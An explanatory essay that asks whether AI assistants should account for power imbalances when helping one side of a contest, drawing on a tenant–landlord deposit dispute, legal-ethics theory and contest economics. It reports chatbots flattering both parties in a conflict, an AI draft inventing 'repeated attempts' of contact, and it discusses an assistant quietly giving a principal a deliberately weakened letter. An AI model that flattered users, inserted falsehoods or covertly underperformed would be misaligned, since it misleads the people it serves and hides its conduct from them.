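# Should AI assistants weigh the power imbalance their help creates between competing parties?

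## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft documents and carry out tasks for their users. Some of those users are competing with someone. They may want a better price from a seller, a stronger case than the other side's, more votes than a rival candidate, or a larger share of a market. Helping them also changes the gap in power between them and the other side, which may already be wide. Whether an assistant should take that gap into account is a question for the companies that write the rules for assistants and for anyone who has to judge how assistants behave. Lawyers, negotiators and lobbyists have faced versions of this question for much longer.

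### One deposit, two requests

Suppose a tenant in New York City moves out of an apartment, and the company that owns it keeps $2,400 of the deposit for cleaning and repainting. The tenant believes the apartment was clean, has never written a legal letter, and asks an assistant to draft a demand for the money. The company has 8,000 apartments and a legal department. That same afternoon, one of its employees asks the same assistant for a reply that will persuade the tenant to drop the matter.

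Disputes like this are common. *Access to housing justice* (Runyon, 2025) reported that deposits in New York City tie up half a billion dollars at any given time, and that tenants had filed nearly 5,000 official complaints about illegally withheld deposits since 2023. Landlords there have 14 days to return a deposit, less the cost of any damage, and a chatbot called Depositron will draft the tenant's letter, according to Brick Underground's *Didn't get your security deposit returned in NYC?* (2025). In Amherst, New York, 23-year-old Chris Maloney ran his tenancy agreement through ChatGPT after his landlord deducted about $1,000, and then sued successfully, according to Newsflare's *Man successfully sued landlord over deposit money dispute with help of ChatGPT*. In CPS Homes' *Tenants, ChatGPT and the Private Rented Sector* (2026), a British letting agent has no doubt that landlords use ChatGPT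 too.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an assistant acts: the tenant in one conversation, the company in the other. The word has a place in the developers' own rules. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, use it for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Other people's interests can still matter, but their instructions do not bind. (Anthropic itself and the businesses that build products on Claude are also principals in that document. In a contest the one that matters is usually the user.)

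The opposing party is whoever stands to lose if the principal gains. The tenant is the principal in one conversation and the opposing party in the other, and the company's roles are the reverse, so neither term implies anything about who is weaker or who is right.

Competitive advice is help that is valuable to the principal partly because it helps them beat someone else. The demand letter is an example, but instructions for removing a wine stain from a carpet before the inspection are not, although they might save the tenant just as much money. The definition includes "partly" because much advice is mixed. An explanation of the 14-day rule, for instance, strengthens the tenant's position and also tells the tenant what the law is.

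A power imbalance is a lasting difference between parties in money, information, skill, alternatives or influence over the rules. The company has the advantage in all five. It can pay lawyers, it has photographs and records from thousands of earlier departures, its staff do this every week, it can wait for the money while the tenant needs it for the next deposit, and it wrote the lease. A tenant who has flu on the day of the hearing is also at a disadvantage, but only a temporary one. The landlord is not always the stronger party. *ChatGPT Is Fuelling Tribunal Claims* (Waugh, 2026) addresses New Zealand landlords who manage their own property and dread a 50-page complaint drafted by a chatbot. An owner with one flat may well be weaker than a tenant who is a solicitor.

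### Tactics, losses and lasting shifts

Someone who feels uneasy about helping the company could be objecting to any of three things, and people often run them together.

One kind of harm comes from a tactic, such as a lie or a threat. An assistant can introduce a lie without anyone asking for it. Terms.Law's legal commentary *Why AI-Generated Security Deposit Demand Letters Can Backfire* (2025) describes a tenant who mentions having tried to get in touch several times. The model's draft turns this into "repeated attempts over several weeks", but the record shows a single voicemail. The company, in turn, might threaten to sue over damage that it knows does not exist. Such tactics are wrong whoever is stronger, so the tenant's weakness does not excuse the exaggeration. It may also defeat the tenant's claim once the landlord's lawyer produces the messages.

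Any fair contest also imposes a loss on one side. If the tenant's letter is accurate and the company pays, the company is $2,400 poorer, but nobody has wronged it. If the company has honest photographs of a ruined wall and keeps the money, nobody has wronged the tenant either. The loss probably hurts the tenant far more than it would hurt the company, which may be a reason for sympathy or public assistance, but it does not make the company's letter a wrong against the tenant.

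The third thing is a lasting shift in who holds power. Suppose the company, which has two thousand tenants leaving its flats each year, now asks for standard replies to all of them, a test of which wording makes the most people give up, and a revised lease that makes claims harder to bring. Everything in these documents is true and lawful. If an extra one in ten of those tenants drops a valid claim worth $800, the company gains $160,000 a year, some of which it can spend on improving these methods. No single letter contains a wrong of the first kind, and each tenant has lost only one small dispute, but the next tenant starts from a worse position than the last.

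*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies a related formal problem, in which an assistant's help to a user reduces a bystander's agency. In simulated grid worlds containing all three, this happened in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the setting, and its frequency depended strongly on the assistant's objective and capability. The result shows that an assistant can weaken someone's position without malice or foul tactics. The study did not measure how often this happens in real disputes, where courts, competitors and the bystander's own assistant can push back.

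A lasting shift in power need not be bad. If every tenant in the city learns the 14-day rule, power shifts too, and few people outside the property business would mind. Askell and colleagues likewise treat the pursuit of legitimate power and advantage as part of ordinary economic and political life. Lasting shifts need a separate category from the other two because someone who checks each request only for lies and threats will miss them.

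### Zero-sum and positive-sum contests

A contest is zero-sum when one side's gains equal the other's losses. Taken alone, the dispute over the $2,400 deposit is zero-sum, because the company keeps whatever the tenant doesn't recover. In a positive-sum contest, some outcomes give the parties more in total than others, so helping one side can benefit both.

Most real contests are only partly zero-sum. Suppose that going to court would cost the tenant $300 in fees and lost wages and the company $900 in staff and legal time, that each side bears its own costs, and that the court is equally likely to award the tenant all of the $2,400 in dispute or nothing. The tenant's expected result is 1,200 − 300 = $900. The company expects to keep 1,200 − 900 = $300. Any settlement in which the company returns between $900 and $2,100 leaves both better off than a hearing would. Within that range, each dollar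 one side gains is a dollar the other loses, but an assistant that helps one side reach such a settlement also benefits the other.

The value of competitive advice to one party also depends on who else has it. A tenant gains from being the only side with a skilled drafter, but the gain may vanish if the company acquires one just as good. In the contest formula that economists use for this, each side's chances depend on its strength relative to the other's, so doubling both strengths leaves the chances unchanged. The most hopeful argument for ignoring power imbalances altogether is therefore that the assistant's effects on the balance cancel if everybody has it.

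They cancel only if both parties use the assistant and it multiplies their strength by the same factor, though. There are reasons to expect one side to gain more, but they point in opposite directions. A tenant who had no adviser before gains more from a competent one than a company with a legal department does. But the company can apply one good answer to 2,000 departures, while the tenant uses it once. Even if the gains cancel perfectly, the assistant can create extra work. Waugh complains that a growing number of tenants use AI to inflate small issues and take them straight to the tribunal. A property manager is hardly a neutral witness, but longer complaints do need longer replies, and somebody has to read both. The tribunal also has a better chance of getting the answer right if both sides' papers become more accurate, even when neither side has gained on the other.

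### Three candidate answers

All three answers below share a floor: the assistant does not supply lies or unlawful threats to anyone. They disagree about honest, lawful help.

Under pure service, the assistant ignores the imbalance and does its best for whoever is asking. The tenant gets a good letter, and the company gets both a good reply and its system for 2,000 departures. This view resembles neutral partisanship, an old position in legal ethics on which an adviser pursues the client's lawful ends without judging them. It can also be defended on grounds of access. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expresses the company's belief in AI that many people can use and help shape, rather than AI whose benefits a few control, and an assistant that serves everyone equally well seems like a step in that direction. The weak point is that equal access does not guarantee equal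 gain, since one party may be able to multiply the help far more than the other.

Under constant weighing, the assistant treats the imbalance as one consideration in every competitive request. It might write a fuller letter for the tenant than for the company, or suggest to the company that it refund part of the money. The argument for this is that small effects still matter, and a widely used assistant produces many of them. The argument against it is that the assistant would have to make millions of difficult judgments about people it usually knows nothing about, estimating who is stronger, how much its help matters, and whether the stronger party is in the right. Its principals would also have reason to doubt that it was on their side.

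The threshold rule combines the two. Below some threshold of expected effect, the assistant behaves as it would under pure service, and above it, the assistant treats the imbalance as a reason to act. Both single letters would presumably fall below the threshold, but the company's system for all its departing tenants might not. The rule spares the assistant most of the guesswork, but someone has to decide where to set the threshold and what it measures: the money at stake, the number of people affected, how long the shift will last, how hard it would be to reverse. The company could also get around the threshold by splitting up its request. It could ask for 2,000 letters one at a time, each below the threshold, and together they would have the same effect as a system that exceeded it.

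### How an assistant differs from a human adviser

Much of the thinking about advisers' duties concerns humans with a limited number of clients. Four differences between human advisers and AI assistants affect how far that thinking applies to AI.

The most obvious difference is scale. If a solicitor declines to act for the property company, one case changes, and the company rings another solicitor. A rule in an assistant applies in every conversation where the situation recurs. Askell and colleagues therefore advise Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the response that works best across all of them, since its decisions resemble policies more than individual choices. Because of this scale, a rule-writer can reasonably be asked to consider the accumulated effect on power imbalances. But a mistaken theory of who deserves extra help would also be repeated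 across conversations, a danger that Askell and colleagues mention.

An assistant may also serve both sides. A law firm checks for conflicts of interest and would not normally advise both the tenant and the company in the same dispute, but an assistant can advise both within an hour, in two unconnected conversations. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested how four chatbots judge both sides of a conflict. They took 1,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, paired each with a version told from the other party's point of view, and required a verdict without explanation. In the consumer apps, as they stood in spring 2026, Gemini 3 Flash found neither party in the wrong in about 21% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 43% and ChatGPT-5.3 in about 45%. The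 product around the model made a large difference, since DeepSeek's rate was 82% and ChatGPT's 20% through the interface that programmers use. These rates may not apply to deposit disputes or to drafting letters, because the study used forced verdicts on quarrels among family and friends, but if an assistant tells both users that they did nothing wrong, at least one of them has received unsound advice.

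It matters because confidence affects what people do next. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version, which tended to affirm them, came away more certain that they had been right and less willing to repair the conflict than those who talked to a version that did not. In the deposit example, if the tenant now expects a 90% chance of winning and the company puts the tenant's chances at 10%, the tenant will reject any offer below $1,860 and the company will pay at most $1,140. The range of settlements that would have benefited both has disappeared, though neither side has become stronger.

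An assistant usually has only one side's account. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how assistants trust their users, includes a test case in which the user wants a deposit dispute letter based on their own description of the flat's condition. Human lawyers also begin with the client's story, but they can ask for the inspection report, write to the other side and take time to think. Askell and colleagues note that Claude often cannot verify claims, gather more information or consult a colleague, and that it may be the target of deliberate deception. Any rule that favours the weaker party faces this problem. A solicitor knows who is paying the bill, but the company's employee can simply tell an assistant "I'm a small landlord with one flat".

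Finally, one company writes an assistant's rules. A solicitor answers to courts and to a professional body that the solicitor's employer does not control. ChatGPT's rules come from OpenAI, which writes the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave) and trains the models to stay within the limits it sets. Developers and users give directions within those limits (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on how to write model specs. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a conversational assistant has no fiduciary duty to its user, meaning no legal obligation to put the user's interests first, and could favour an advertiser without the user knowing.

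This last difference complicates every answer except pure service. An assistant that leans towards the tenant is applying its developer's opinion about which parties have too much power to a very large number of disputes, involving people who did not choose that developer as a judge. The developer is a large company with its own customers and political interests, and some of its users will be in contests with it.

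## May an adviser ignore the weaker side? The answers of legal ethics

Lawyers and philosophers have argued about neutral partisanship, the legal version of pure service, since the 1970s. They often call it the standard conception of the lawyer's role. Under this conception, lawyers also bear no responsibility for the morality of the ends they serve, as Wu notes in *Ross, Moral Intuitionism, and the Role-Differentiated Amorality of Lawyers* (2025). The conception depends on role morality, the idea that a job can permit or require acts that would otherwise be wrong.

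A variation on the deposit case illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the company sent its list of deductions on the twentieth day after the tenant left. A New York landlord who misses the 14-day deadline generally forfeits the right to keep any of the deposit. The company's lawyer has noticed that the list was late, but the tenant, whose letter discusses only how clean the apartment was, has not. The company wants a reply that argues accurately about the cleaning and doesn't mention the deadline.

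### Friendship and access to law

Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor, wrote the best-known defence of such a lawyer, *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976). He starts from ordinary morality, which lets people be partial. Parents may pay for their own child's piano lessons even when the money would do more good elsewhere. Fried holds that justice is not everything and that we may "reserve a portion of our concern and bestow it where we will" (quoted in Kennedy 2025). He sees a lawyer as a special-purpose friend who adopts the client's interests as their own, but only in the client's dealings with the law. People need such friends because the law is too complicated for most of them to use alone, and a right is worth little to someone who cannot find out about it.

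Fried argues that a lawyer may not lie to people or humiliate them on a client's behalf, because those are the lawyer's own wrongs. But a lawyer may use a valid legal rule for the client even when the result is unjust, because Fried attributes that injustice to the legal system. By this test, the company's lawyer can probably write the letter if it contains nothing false.

Edward Dauer and Arthur Leff objected the following year that the client has to pay for this friend, so the relationship lacks most of what makes friendship valuable. More important here, friendship explains why a lawyer may spend time on one person when others need it more, but it does much less to explain why a stranger should suffer for it. Someone may give up a weekend to help a sister in a dispute with her landlord, but being her sibling does not entitle them to treat the landlord in ways that would otherwise be wrong.

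Pepper (1986), in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role*, builds on Fried but emphasizes the client's autonomy. Pepper argues that the law supplies tools, such as contracts, wills, companies and lawsuits, that let people carry out plans they could not carry out alone. It is good for people to have this power over their own lives, and a society that creates the tools should make them available to everybody. In practice, most people need a lawyer to use them. If lawyers helped only with plans they approved of, access to the law would depend on the conscience of whichever lawyer was available, and the public would live under an oligarchy of lawyers. Pepper therefore thinks the amoral role is morally good. A more recent defence, *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, draws on Pepper and adds the practical advantage that lawyers who act as amoral technicians can perfect their craft without also having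 to study how anyone knows right from wrong.

One objection to Pepper's appeal to equality of access is that clients have to pay for lawyers. Pepper replies that the poor get fewer lawyers because of how society distributes legal help, and that moral screening would not change that. The poor client would still have no lawyer, while the client who could pay would now also have to satisfy the lawyer's conscience. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that screening cures inequality, but it doesn't show that a lawyer may disregard the inequality that exists. Agmon (2020) points out in *Undercutting justice* that the rich have a structural advantage when better representation costs more, and that most of the proposed remedies, such as ethical codes and free legal clinics, don't change that structure. Frederick Wilmot-Smith, as Gilles and Friedman report in *Examining the Case for Socialized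 Law*, wants to replace the market for lawyers with a central system loosely like socialised medicine, so that everyone has access to equal legal talent. Partisanship would be much easier to defend under such a system.

Pepper also raises a harder problem for his own view. The law is supposed to limit what an amoral lawyer does, but American lawyers learn to see law as uncertain and open to manipulation, and sometimes simply as a cost. Suppose that one tenant in twenty notices a missed deadline, and that the company then has to return the $2,400 and pay a $4,800 penalty (New York allows up to twice the deposit if the breach is wilful). Keeping the money earns the company an average of 0.95 × 2,400 − 0.05 × 4,800 = $2,040 more per tenant than returning it to everyone. Pepper notes that advice about enforcement is an accepted part of a lawyer's work, but here it amounts to advice that breaking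 the law pays, because most tenants don't know their rights. The remedy he finds most promising is a "moral dialogue", in which the lawyer tells the client what is wrong with the plan and they discuss it before the client decides.

### The case against neutrality

Richard Wasserstrom made the main complaint before either defence appeared. In *Lawyers as Professionals* (1975) he described the lawyer's conduct as "role-differentiated", meaning that the role makes it proper to put aside considerations that would otherwise count, much as parents may favour their own children. But he thought this left lawyers in "at best" a "simplified moral world" (quoted in Wu), often an amoral one and sometimes an immoral one. He was most willing to accept such conduct in criminal defence, where the client faces the power of the state.

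Other professions also narrow their concerns. But trying to cure disease is good in itself, while trying to win every lawsuit is not, as Wasserstrom argues in a passage reproduced in *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals*. Winning a case for an unpleasant client also usually takes something from someone else, which curing an unpleasant patient usually does not. Competitive advice is like the lawyer's work in this respect.

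According to MIT OpenCourseWare's handout *Session 25*, Wasserstrom also complained that lawyers dominate their clients and treat them paternalistically. People who want advisers to care more about outsiders sometimes overlook this complaint. A lawyer who softens the company's letter for the tenant's sake, without telling the company, is deciding on the company's behalf how hard it should fight.

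Gillers (1986) starts from the premise that a client's act can be lawful but immoral, and so can the act of an agent who knowingly helps. On this view, lawyers who claim to be exempt from such criticism are offering "a demurrer, rather than an answer", a phrase Gillers quotes from the legal scholar Murray Schwartz. They accept the facts but deny that there is a case against them. Luban (2009), in *The adversary system excuse*, an essay first published in 1984, examines the usual ground for this claim, which is that lawyers work in an adversary system, where each side presents its own case and a judge or jury decides. His argument runs as follows, with a step included from his book *Lawyers and Justice* (1988).

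1. People who act for others remain responsible for what they do. If it would be wrong for a neighbour to help the company keep money it has no right to, the company's lawyer needs an excuse.
2. The excuse has four links. The lawyer's duty requires the act, the role requires the duty, the adversary system requires the role, and the system is good.
3. The excuse is therefore only as strong as the case for the system. An institution that does a great deal of good can excuse some serious harm. A mediocre one can't.
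4. The arguments that the adversary system is especially good do not succeed, at least outside criminal cases.
5. What remains is a pragmatic defence: the system is probably no worse than the alternatives, and replacing it would be costly.
6. So modest a defence covers everyday partisanship but not grave wrongs to other people. When the role calls for one of those, the lawyer should refuse.

Unequal resources weaken each of the main arguments at the fourth step. The first is that two partisans uncover the truth better than a single neutral investigator. That may be true when both can investigate, but if only one can pay for an expert, the judge hears one case presented well and the other badly. The second is that the system protects people's rights by giving each side a champion. But against a weak opponent, a champion who takes whatever can be won will win things the client had no right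 to. The third is that justice emerges from the whole system when each lawyer looks after one client. In the deposit case, the tenant has no lawyer, so nobody looks after the tenant's side.

Luban also considers inequality when deciding what to exempt. He accepts zealous criminal defence because it protects individuals from the state, and in *Lawyers and Justice* he extends some of this protection to individuals facing powerful private organisations. An aggressive lawyer for the tenant would then have a better excuse than an equally aggressive lawyer for the company. This position comes closest in the debate to having an adviser weigh the power imbalance.

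The fifth step is the most open to attack, because it depends on how well the adversary system works compared with its alternatives. That is an empirical question, and someone who rated the system more highly than Luban does would excuse more of what lawyers do.

William Simon, a law professor at Columbia, gives lawyers a more direct responsibility. His paper *Ethical Discretion in Lawyering* (Simon 1988) argues that they should seek to "do justice", considering how the merits of the client's claims compare with those of opposing parties and how reliable the standard legal procedures are for resolving the problem. By justice he means legal justice. The review *Reason and Passion in Legal Ethics* explains that the values he wants lawyers to promote come from the law, not from their private morality.

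Under the part about procedure, the imbalance matters if it stops the process from reaching the result that the law requires; the company's wealth does not matter in itself. If the tenant had a competent lawyer, the company's lawyer could leave the missed deadline for that lawyer to find. Because the tenant has nobody, the process is unlikely to correct the error, and more of the responsibility falls on the company's lawyer, who has seen it. A lawyer who followed Simon's view would probably press the company to return the money, and refuse to write a letter that works only if the tenant remains ignorant.

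In *Authoritarian Legal Ethics*, Simon (2012) considers how far such discretion can go. He imagines a 1970s county that occasionally prosecutes pregnant unmarried women under a law against fornication. Most states with such laws have not enforced them for decades. All the women charged so far are people of colour who had sought public healthcare for the poor. One of them can almost certainly escape conviction, but only if she and the father lie about where they were. Simon argues that presenting this perjury might be the course most faithful to the law's own principles for her lawyer. Even a sympathetic reader may hesitate to give an adviser that much latitude, particularly an AI assistant that would apply the same reasoning in thousands of conversations with people who had invented their hardship.

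### Replies since 1999

Three books gave neutral partisanship a new defence: Daniel Markovits's *A Modern Legal Ethics* (2008), Tim Dare's *The Counsel of Rogues?* (2009) and Bradley Wendel's *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010). Simon, who disagrees with all three, observes that each starts from moral pluralism. On this view, people have lasting disagreements about what is right, and the law lets them live together anyway. A lawyer who replaces the law's answer with a private judgment of justice reopens a question the community had settled for the time being.

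Dare defends the standard conception but gives up some of the behaviour that people associate with it. He distinguishes mere-zeal, which secures the client's legal rights, from hyper-zeal, which pursues any advantage that the client can extract from the law. He argues that neutral partisanship requires only mere-zeal from lawyers, and that much of what critics find objectionable is hyper-zeal.

Wendel draws a similar line between a client's legal entitlements, which a lawyer should protect, and a client's interests, which may go far beyond them. He does not accept that this makes lawyers responsible for justice in general. Wendel (2021) denies that the profession's foundational values include justice, the common good or the public interest, a position he calls controversial. He replies to Luban and Simon that lawyers show respect for other people by respecting the law those people share,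 even when the lawyers think it is wrong.

On either view the company's lawyer has reason to object to the letter, because New York law has already taken away the company's right to the money. If the company had met the deadline and had honest photographs of a ruined wall, its lawyer could press the claim hard, even against someone who could barely afford to lose. This test depends on what the law gives each side, so it will appeal to rule-writers who distrust estimates of who is weaker. Its weakness is that the law itself may be unfair, in part because the company's lobbyists may have helped some of the people who wrote it.

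Markovits concedes much more to the critics. In *A Modern Legal Ethics* he maintains that lawyers "unfairly prefer their clients over others", and that their professional duties require them to lie and cheat. Lying here means, in the definition that Wu quotes, asserting something that one privately and correctly disbelieves, and cheating means exploiting others by promoting claims that one privately and correctly thinks undeserving. Markovits doesn't believe that the system's good results could make up for this in the lawyer's own eyes. He argues instead that the role has its own virtue, fidelity, which means keeping one's opinions out of the way so that clients can speak through their lawyer. Courts need this because people accept a judgment more readily when the process has engaged with their side. This argument supports representing the company, but it supports finding the tenant a lawyer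 at least as strongly, since nobody is speaking for the tenant.

Arthur Applbaum, a political philosopher at Harvard, reached the opposite conclusion in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999). One of his central examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king and then the revolutionaries who killed him. Professionals often say that they are not deceiving or killing but advocating or carrying out a sentence. Applbaum replies that the old description still applies, so someone who advocates by misleading a person has still misled them. He also argues that it is not enough for the institution to do good overall, because the people it acts against need a reason to accept it too. Unlike a boxer, who has agreed to be hit, the tenant has not agreed to a contest in which the other side knows the rules and may keep quiet about them.

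Wu offers a different reconciliation, using the moral theory of W. D. Ross. Ross believed that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, promoting justice and not harming others, and must judge which matters most in each case. Wu argues that on this account the lawyer's role does not separate lawyers from ordinary morality. This helps the lawyer less than it seems to, because if loyalty to a client is one duty among several, the lawyer must weigh harm to the tenant before setting it aside.

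### What professional rules require

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states adopt with their own changes. In England and Wales, barristers, who specialise in appearing in court, work under the cab-rank rule, which is named after the taxi driver who must accept the next passenger in the queue.

| Rule | What it requires or permits | Protection for the weaker side | Judging the client |
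|---|---|---|---|
| ABA 1.2(b) | Representing someone does not endorse their views or activities | None | Leaves the lawyer free to disapprove |
| ABA 1.16(b)(4) | A lawyer may withdraw if the client insists on action the lawyer finds repugnant or fundamentally disagrees with | Indirect | Permits it |
| ABA 2.1 | A lawyer must advise candidly and may raise moral, economic, social and political factors | Indirect | Permits it |
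| ABA 3.1 | Claims and defences need a basis in law and fact that is not frivolous | Protects any opponent | Requires a check on legal merit only |
| ABA 4.3 | A lawyer must not pretend to be disinterested when dealing with someone who has no lawyer, and must not give them legal advice if interests may conflict, except to get a lawyer | Direct | Does not address it |
| ABA 4.4(a) | A lawyer must not use means whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden someone | Protects any opponent | Does not address it |
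| Cab-rank rule | A self-employed barrister must take a suitable case, whatever they think of the client or the cause | Helps unpopular clients who have funding | Forbids refusal on that ground |

None of these rules mentions wealth or power. Rule 4.3 comes closest, because it protects people without lawyers, who are usually the weaker party. It stops the company's lawyer from posing as a neutral expert, but it also stops that lawyer from advising the tenant about the deadline. Rule 2.1 allows the lawyer to urge the company to pay, and Rule 1.16 may allow the lawyer to withdraw. If the lawyer does neither, a carefully worded letter about the cleaning probably breaks no rule. A sentence claiming that the company is entitled to the money might, since a separate rule forbids false statements of law as well as fact. Wendel's and Dare's theories hold lawyers to a higher standard here than the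 Model Rules do.

Only the cab-rank rule forbids a lawyer to turn a client away out of disapproval, and it is narrower than its reputation suggests. It does not bind solicitors, who deal with clients directly and can usually choose them. A barrister may also refuse a case that does not offer a proper fee. The rule therefore stops barristers from blocking someone's access to a court on grounds of conscience but still lets them do so over money, which is very nearly Pepper's position.

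### Do the arguments transfer to an AI assistant?

Fried's argument applies poorly to AI assistants. He argues that a person may favour someone, but an assistant that advises both the tenant and the company within the same hour has not chosen either as a friend. His point that people need help to use a complicated legal system still applies.

Pepper's argument applies better to AI assistants, though licensing complicates it. Lawyers control access to law partly because the state forbids unlicensed people to practise it. No state gives an assistant that monopoly, so a user it refuses can try another assistant or a library. But the United States has over a million lawyers, whose moral views differ widely, while a few companies build the leading assistants. If those companies adopted the same view of who deserves help, a user might find nobody to ask. Pepper's fear of an oligarchy therefore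 applies more strongly to them than to lawyers. His premise of equal access also fits a cheap assistant better than an expensive lawyer.

His argument supports helping people to use the law, and it covers both letters in the original deposit case. But it does not obviously cover the company's test of which wording makes the most tenants give up, because wording that deters valid claims would score as well as wording that deters invalid ones. Dare would call running such a test hyper-zeal. An assistant can recognise it from the request, without investigating any tenant's case or knowing how rich the company is.

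Luban's argument also applies to AI assistants, which have less of an excuse than lawyers do. Most competitive advice never comes before a judge, so an assistant that helps with a salary negotiation or a price war can't appeal to the adversary system. Critics of neutral partisanship can already make the same point about most legal work, and this is the second objection Pepper tries to answer. Murray Schwartz argued in 1978 that lawyers should be morally accountable for what they do in negotiations, even if advocates in court are not. A market or an election may justify an assistant's help in some other way, but someone has to make that case for each kind of contest.

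Personal accountability is another difficulty. Neutral partisanship excuses lawyers from moral blame, but they still have to sign their filings and answer for them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented. When a tenant sends a letter drafted by an AI assistant, no professional has to answer for it. The letter is in the tenant's name, so if its contents are false, Markovits's charge of lying falls mainly on the tenant. The developer may be answerable for the system, but it has probably never seen the letter.

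Charles Curtis, in a 1951 article that Pepper quotes, observed that people who act for others work to a lower standard than they would apply to themselves, and lower than their clients would apply. The lawyer assumes that the client wants every advantage, and the client assumes that the lawyer knows what is normal. An assistant could easily do the same by making threats the default in every demand letter. It takes little effort to ask whether the tenant wants to threaten a lawsuit or would rather keep a good reference.

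Under the ABA rules, the right to decline protects the individual lawyer's conscience. It is uncertain whether an assistant has anything similar to protect, and when it refuses, it is largely applying its developer's policy. That removes one reason for allowing refusals but leaves another, that some help does too much harm to others. It also makes it important how the assistant refuses. Simon and Wendel disagree about Daniel Bibb, a Manhattan prosecutor who investigated a case for two years, concluded that the defendants were innocent, and went to court because his superiors told him to. Bibb did not attack witnesses he believed truthful, and he shared strategic information with the defence. Luban praised him. Wendel thought he had disrespected the legal system, since the decision belonged to his superiors. Simon replied that Bibb disputed his superiors' good faith and had given up only advantages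 of doubtful legitimacy.

Whoever is right about Bibb, he was a prosecutor working for the public, so his case is poor support for doing the same to a private client. The company's employee who receives a deliberately weak letter does not know that anything is wrong, and so cannot correct it or go elsewhere. A lawyer who withdraws must take reasonable steps to protect the client's interests, such as giving notice and time to find another lawyer. An assistant that will do only part of a task can meet the same standard by saying which part it has left out.

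Of the rules in legal ethics, those on conflicts of interest are the hardest to apply to AI assistants. ABA Rule 1.7 bars a lawyer from acting for one client directly against another unless both give informed written consent, and even consent doesn't allow it if the two are opponents in the same lawsuit. Other rules generally extend the bar to everyone in the lawyer's firm. Under these rules, a developer whose assistant advises both the tenant and the company would be in violation thousands of times a day.

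The two reasons for the rule don't apply equally to AI assistants, though. The first is secrecy, since a lawyer who knows both sides' plans may let something slip. Separate conversations largely solve this, as long as the product does keep them separate. The second is loyalty. An assistant can work entirely for the user in each conversation, but its developer earns more from a company with 8,000 apartments than from a tenant on a free account. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to favour the stronger party, and users have little means of checking whether the assistant favours it too.

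Giving the assistant some loyalty to both sides would not remove the conflict. Pepper quotes the law professor Albert Alschuler, who wrote that if lawyers became as loyal to opposing parties as to their clients, "The clients would only have judges". An assistant that weighed the imbalance in every request would be in much the same position, except that a judge hears from both sides and the assistant usually hears from one. If the tenant and the company chose to consult it together, it could act openly as a mediator. The ABA has a separate rule for that role, which requires a lawyer serving as mediator to tell people who have no lawyer that the mediator is not representing them.

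Rule 1.7 also applies when the lawyer's own interests might significantly limit the work, and again the client must consent in writing. A user who asks an assistant to draft a claim against its developer, or a letter opposing a law that the developer supports, gets no equivalent warning unless the developer chooses to provide one.

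## Estimating how far help shifts a contest

Writers on legal ethics mainly ask what an adviser may do to the weaker side. They pay less attention to how much the adviser's help changes the result, but a threshold rule needs some estimate of that effect. The economists' contest formula provides one, although its inputs are hard to measure.

### Tullock's formula

The economist Gordon Tullock used the formula to study rent-seeking, in which people spend resources competing for a prize such as a monopoly licence. If one side puts in effort x and the other puts in effort y, the first side's chance of winning is

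x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that lawsuits and election campaigns are the same general kind of contest. Effort means anything that improves a side's chances, such as money, hours or a better letter. The exponent r, which *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) calls the "discriminatory power", sets how strongly effort affects the outcome. When r is close to zero, the contest is almost a coin toss, and when r is very large, the side that puts in more effort nearly always wins.

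With r = 1 the contest works like a raffle, which is how *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) explains it. Suppose the property company in the deposit dispute holds eight tickets and the tenant holds two. The company wins 80% of the time. (All the efforts and multipliers here and below are illustrations, not measurements.)

An assistant that doubles both sides' efforts, from 8 and 2 to 16 and 4, leaves the company's chance of winning at 80%. If it instead adds 4 to each side, the efforts become 12 and 6 and the company's chance falls to 67%. If the assistant doubles only the company's effort, the company's chance rises to 89%. If it doubles only the tenant's, the company's chance falls to 67%.

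Only the ratio of the efforts matters. The odds in the company's favour are (x/y)^r, so multiplying the company's effort by a and the tenant's by b multiplies those odds by (a/b)^r. Twelve against six and eight against four are both two to one, so they give the same answer.

### Why equal access can change the gap

Equal access to help may not multiply both sides' efforts equally. The gap narrows if the weaker side gains proportionally more and widens if the stronger side does. If the company triples its effort while the tenant manages only one and a half times as much, their efforts rise from 8 and 2 to 24 and 3. The company's chance of winning is then 89%, the same as if it had doubled its effort and the tenant had received no help.

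Experiments have found that AI help can either narrow or widen gaps in performance. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, with or without an AI assistant. Without it, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. With it, the difference was 0.139, so equal access closed about three-quarters of the gap. The participants were not competing, but the scores can be roughly converted into chances of winning. If scores in each group followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of one, and the better email won, a random member of the more educated group would beat a random member of the other about 65% of the time without AI and 54% when both had it.

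*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) found the opposite in a real contest. In spring 2023, 142 students at two Spanish universities debated public policy one-on-one. After a first round without AI, half of them received ChatGPT and 20 minutes of training. Among students who had scored in the top half in the first round, those with ChatGPT then scored 5.2% higher than those without. Students in the bottom half did not benefit.

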